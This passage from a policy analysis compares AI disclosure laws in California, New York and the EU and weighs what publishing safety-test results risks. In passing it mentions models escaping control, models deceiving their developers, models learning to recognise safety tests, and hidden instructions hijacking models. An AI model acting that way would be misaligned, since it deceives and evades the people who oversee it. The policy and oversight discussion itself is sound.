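Arguments like these persuaded a group of scholars who advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry, listing gaps in what the public knows about training data, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects after release. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies would publish information to clear standards and outsiders would check it. The group also favoured protection for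 whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for independent evaluators and a system for reporting harm after release.

Several of these measures reduce the conflict between transparency and security. An evaluator with legal protection can test a developer's claim without publishing an attack, and a whistleblower can take a withheld result to officials without showing it to criminals. Competition is harder to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues count it as a benefit of transparency, since better-informed buyers can reward better products. In the race models, however, well-informed rivals can also cut corners on safety in order to compete.

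Confidential reports to officials would avoid much of that danger, as they do in Ding's model, and would be enough to reach the payoff of 6.2. But this assumes that the officials block the models that fail the test. If they let half of those models through, perhaps under pressure from the industry, the expected payoff falls to 2.1. The public can't tell that this is happening when the results are secret.

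## What disclosure rules require and which of these harms they risk

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require developers to publish some information and to give some to officials in confidence. The European Union's AI Act does the same but requires developers to give officials more detail. None of the three laws requires developers to publish exact test scores.

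### What California and New York require

Both state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

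California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information counts as the report.

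Every three months, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymous totals every year from 2027.

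New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and their frameworks must describe their practices "in detail". They need the state's agreement to report on internal models less often than every three months, whereas California lets them choose another reasonable schedule.

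### What the European Union requires

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses of AI, but did not propose changing either of these dates.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation that officials can request, give other documentation to firms that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have extra duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test the model, including by simulating attacks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

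Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 normally give the AI Office a full report on each model by the time of release. They publish a shortened version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summary of training data, and sometimes a shortened model report |
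| What officials see in confidence | Summaries of risks from internal models, and incident reports | The same | Full model report, technical documentation and incident reports |
| When the main report is due | By release | By release | By release, to officials |
| Exact scores or summaries | Summaries | Summaries | Detailed results for officials, summaries for the public |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
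| Duty to test | Only as the developer's framework promises | Only as the developer's framework promises | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

The public report covers AI models that rivals can usually test for themselves, while results for AI models still inside the company go to officials. This division matches much of the policy implied by the race and warning models.

### What the state laws miss

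A duty to publish can discourage testing unless a duty to test comes with it, as Polinsky and Shavell showed. The state laws impose only part of a duty to test. A developer has to run the tests it promises in its framework, but it writes the framework itself. New York can fine a large developer for breaking a promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to make few precise promises. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored already relied on phrases such as "may consider".

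The fines are also small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first-violation maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. If a developer could save $20 million in sales by hiding a bad result and had an even chance of being caught, its expected fine for a first violation would be $500,000. Embarrassment might deter it more than the fine.

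The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Otherwise, the incident must involve catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal seems to meet none of these conditions, so even a 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied to a similar breach of an American agency's website.

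Confidential reports may also fail to reach the people who can fix the problem. California's law lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's lets officials share them with other government bodies, but neither law sets up a way to warn the makers of vulnerable software. In Ding's model, confidential reports reduce accidents only because defenders act on them, so a report that never reaches defenders would keep rivals from speeding up but would not reduce accidents.

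Both laws may also prevent developers from quietly giving defenders early access to a model. They treat a model as deployed once any outside party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A programme like Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Mythos, therefore looks like deployment, and a developer covered by either law would have to publish at least a redacted report by the time its partners got access.

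### Whether federal law will override the states

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

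So far the states have gone ahead with their laws. New York opened its registration website for large developers in November 2026. A week later its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, so these three states would influence practice across the whole country.

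Both state laws also let state officials allow developers to follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), it is unclear whether this option would protect the laws from a federal challenge.

### From model cards to system cards

The document at the centre of these laws began as a much shorter one, the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, posted in 2018 and published in 2019. Each machine-learning model would come with a page or two describing its intended uses, its training and test data, and its accuracy for different groups of people. A buyer could see, for instance, that a face-recognition model made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

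Safety also depends on the filters, tools and monitoring around a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea of a system card that covers all of these. Meta published 22 such cards about the AI behind Facebook and Instagram, written for ordinary users. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards are much more technical and focus on safety tests. Google still publishes model cards, while Microsoft calls its equivalents "transparency notes". Buyers struggle to compare products because these documents have no standard format.

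OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, contains the kinds of results that the laws now require developers to summarise. The table sorts the card's main items by who most needs them and the most likely harm from publishing them in full.

| Item | Who most needs it | Likeliest harm |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model gets facts wrong | Buyers and insurers | Distorted testing, if developers train for the published test |
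| How often hidden instructions in a web page or file can hijack it | Firms that use the model | Lost insurance, and help to attackers |
| Ability to help with biological weapons | Officials and vetted experts | Help to attackers |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Officials and defenders | Help to attackers, and racing |
| METR's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes | Officials and forecasters | Overreaction, and racing |
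| Ability to do AI research | Officials | Racing |
| Tendency to deceive, as tested by outside researchers | Officials and other researchers | Distorted testing, if models learn to recognise the tests |
| How the safeguards work | Vetted testers | Help to attackers |

Publishing most of these items does limited harm because anyone could pay to use GPT-5 and run similar tests. The main exceptions are results from tests of the model without its safeguards, which outsiders can't repeat. These results are the most useful to attackers, but readers also have to rely on the developer's honesty about them, so it matters a great deal who else is allowed to check them.

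### How the remedies work and where they conflict

Delaying publication helps most when it gives firms time to buy insurance or defenders time to fix weaknesses. The state laws require publication by release, which is late enough to limit racing but often too early for insurance or repairs to be in place. Waiting longer, however, leaves buyers to choose a model without knowing the result. A developer could reduce this conflict by publishing its overall assessment at release and the specific weaknesses later.

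Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose something similar, a card with a running list of the safety flaws a developer has fixed, each with its own reference number, like those security researchers already give software flaws. The list would help firms that update promptly, but firms running an old downloaded copy of a model would remain exposed to every flaw listed.

Coarse thresholds replace a score with a grade, such as above or below a danger level. They can preserve some insurance, as the two-grade stress test did, and they give attackers less help in choosing a model. They are less reliable against racing. Suppose that, in the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, two teams have capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 1, and the only information published is whether each team is above or below 1. Half the time both teams get the same grade. Each then knows that its rival is fairly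 close, and the risk of disaster is 67%, the same as the average for those cases if capabilities were published in full. Even if the race were safe whenever the grades differed, the overall risk would be 33%, no lower than if nothing were published.

If every leading model falls on the same side of a threshold, rivals learn nothing from the results, but buyers can't learn which model is safer either. Coarse grades can also make overreaction worse, because they are less precise but just as public. In Morris and Shin's model, making a public signal less precise can lower welfare.

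Publishing only grades also makes results harder for outsiders to check. Singh and colleagues could not have exposed the inflated scores on Chatbot Arena with only a list of passes and fails. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as highly capable in biology as a precaution. A reader who saw only the grade could not tell whether OpenAI had found clear evidence or was being cautious.

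Confidential reports avoid that loss of detail and, unless they leak, keep results from rivals. In Ding's example, a confidential report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4 points. If a rival always sped up after a leak, the report would do more good than harm if the chance of a leak was below one half.

This limits how widely officials should share reports. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange them over a secure system that financial regulators already use. If each office that received a report had a separate 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be 14% with three offices, and most of the benefit would remain. With 14 offices, the chance would exceed one half. Sharing would still be worthwhile if the additional offices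 did enough to prevent accidents, which depends on whether they could act on the reports.

Simultaneous release gives everyone the result at the same moment, which stops insiders from trading on early news, as the one informed farmer did in Hirshleifer's example. But it also denies defenders a head start. Several of the banks that tested Mythos early also trade shares, including shares in companies the results could affect. Regulators could give defenders the result first and forbid them to trade on it, though this would be hard to enforce across dozens of organisations. Simultaneous release also doesn't prevent overreaction, because it ensures that all readers know the others have seen the result.

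A developer can publish most of a report and redact the dangerous parts. Both state laws allow redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. Neither law requires anyone to compare the redacted version with the full one before publication. Without that check, some developers will claim that a merely embarrassing result is dangerous, as half of those claiming danger did in the earlier example.

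Outside auditors could make this comparison. In September 2026 California passed two laws that set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). New York is setting up a $55 million research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help the state review developers' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). An auditor who sees everything can make up for much of what coarse grades and redactions hide from the public. But each additional auditor could also leak the results, and the public has to trust the auditor's word.

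### How a duty of openness can raise prices

Openness can also do harm through prices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, which they revised in November 2026, study a developer that charges another firm to use its AI model. The firm has to adapt the model to its own product. Openness, η, measures how much reusable technical information and how many tools the developer publishes. Adapting the model to reach quality Q costs the firm

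cQ²/(1 + η),

where c is a constant, so openness makes this work cheaper.

In a second period, a rival offers its own model. The firm now has experience with the original model, which divides the cost of adapting it again by 1 + kQ₁. Here Q₁ is the quality it reached in the first period and k measures how much experience helps. But the information the developer published also works with the rival's model, and divides the cost of adapting that one by 1 + η. If both models are otherwise equally open and have the same fee, the firm stays with the original developer only if

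kQ₁ ≥ η.

A developer that wants to keep its customer can publish less, or charge a low fee at first so that the customer uses the model more and gains experience. If a law requires full openness, neither strategy works. The developer expects to lose the customer, so it charges as much as it can in the meantime.

The table uses one set of numbers from the paper, in which the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5 and openness can be at most 1.5. Welfare is the three companies' profits plus the benefit to users. Under the law, the developer always charges 2.5 in the first period.

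| Value of experience (k) | First fee without the law | Openness without the law | Welfare without the law | Welfare with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 59.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

In the last row, the law raises openness only slightly but makes the first fee five times as high. The firm puts less work into adapting the model, and first-period quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Cheaper adaptation of the rival's model raises second-period quality from 13.6 to 14.1, but this gain is smaller than the first-period loss. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

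With these numbers, the trap is small and rare. It occurs only when k is above about 0.257, and the analysis stops at about 0.267. The loss in the last row is 3%, while the law more than doubles welfare in the second row. The trap can also disappear if the firm's experience helps it adapt the rival's model.

The model applies only loosely to the disclosure laws, because a summary of safety tests doesn't help a customer switch to another developer. Xu and colleagues note that the EU's documentation duties need not make a model's resources as publicly reusable as full openness would. They caution that their model doesn't establish that sending information to a regulator in confidence would avoid the trap or raise total welfare, even though the rival's model would get no easier to adapt. Leaks, the cost of compliance and the value of oversight would all affect the answer.

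### What developers, legislators and critics want

The leading developers have mostly accepted the state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though it would have preferred federal rules. OpenAI supports basing a national standard on the framework that California, New York and Illinois share, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. This support is weak evidence that the laws work, because developers can do best under rules that require them to publish results but not to test. But OpenAI also backed California's audit laws and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do, which goes beyond publishing results.

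Other companies want fewer requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's audit laws because it feared they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

California's legislators concluded that voluntary reports were too inconsistent to protect the public, but they chose a modest remedy, SB 53, which an analysis for the California Assembly called a "very light-touch approach". Governor Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In September 2026, however, Newsom ordered state agencies to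 develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

Critics object that a developer can comply with these laws and still release a dangerous model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce minimum safety standards. It praised the RAISE Act as it then stood for barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the rewritten act contains no such ban. An earlier draft had also required outside audits, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither New York nor California kept that requirement.

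In the deploy-or-hold example, seeing a test result helped only if somebody then kept the failed models off the market, which supports the critics on that point. Neither state law gives officials a general power to do this, so the result has an effect only if buyers, investors or courts act on it. New York's act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights intact, and a published risk assessment could be evidence of what the developer knew.
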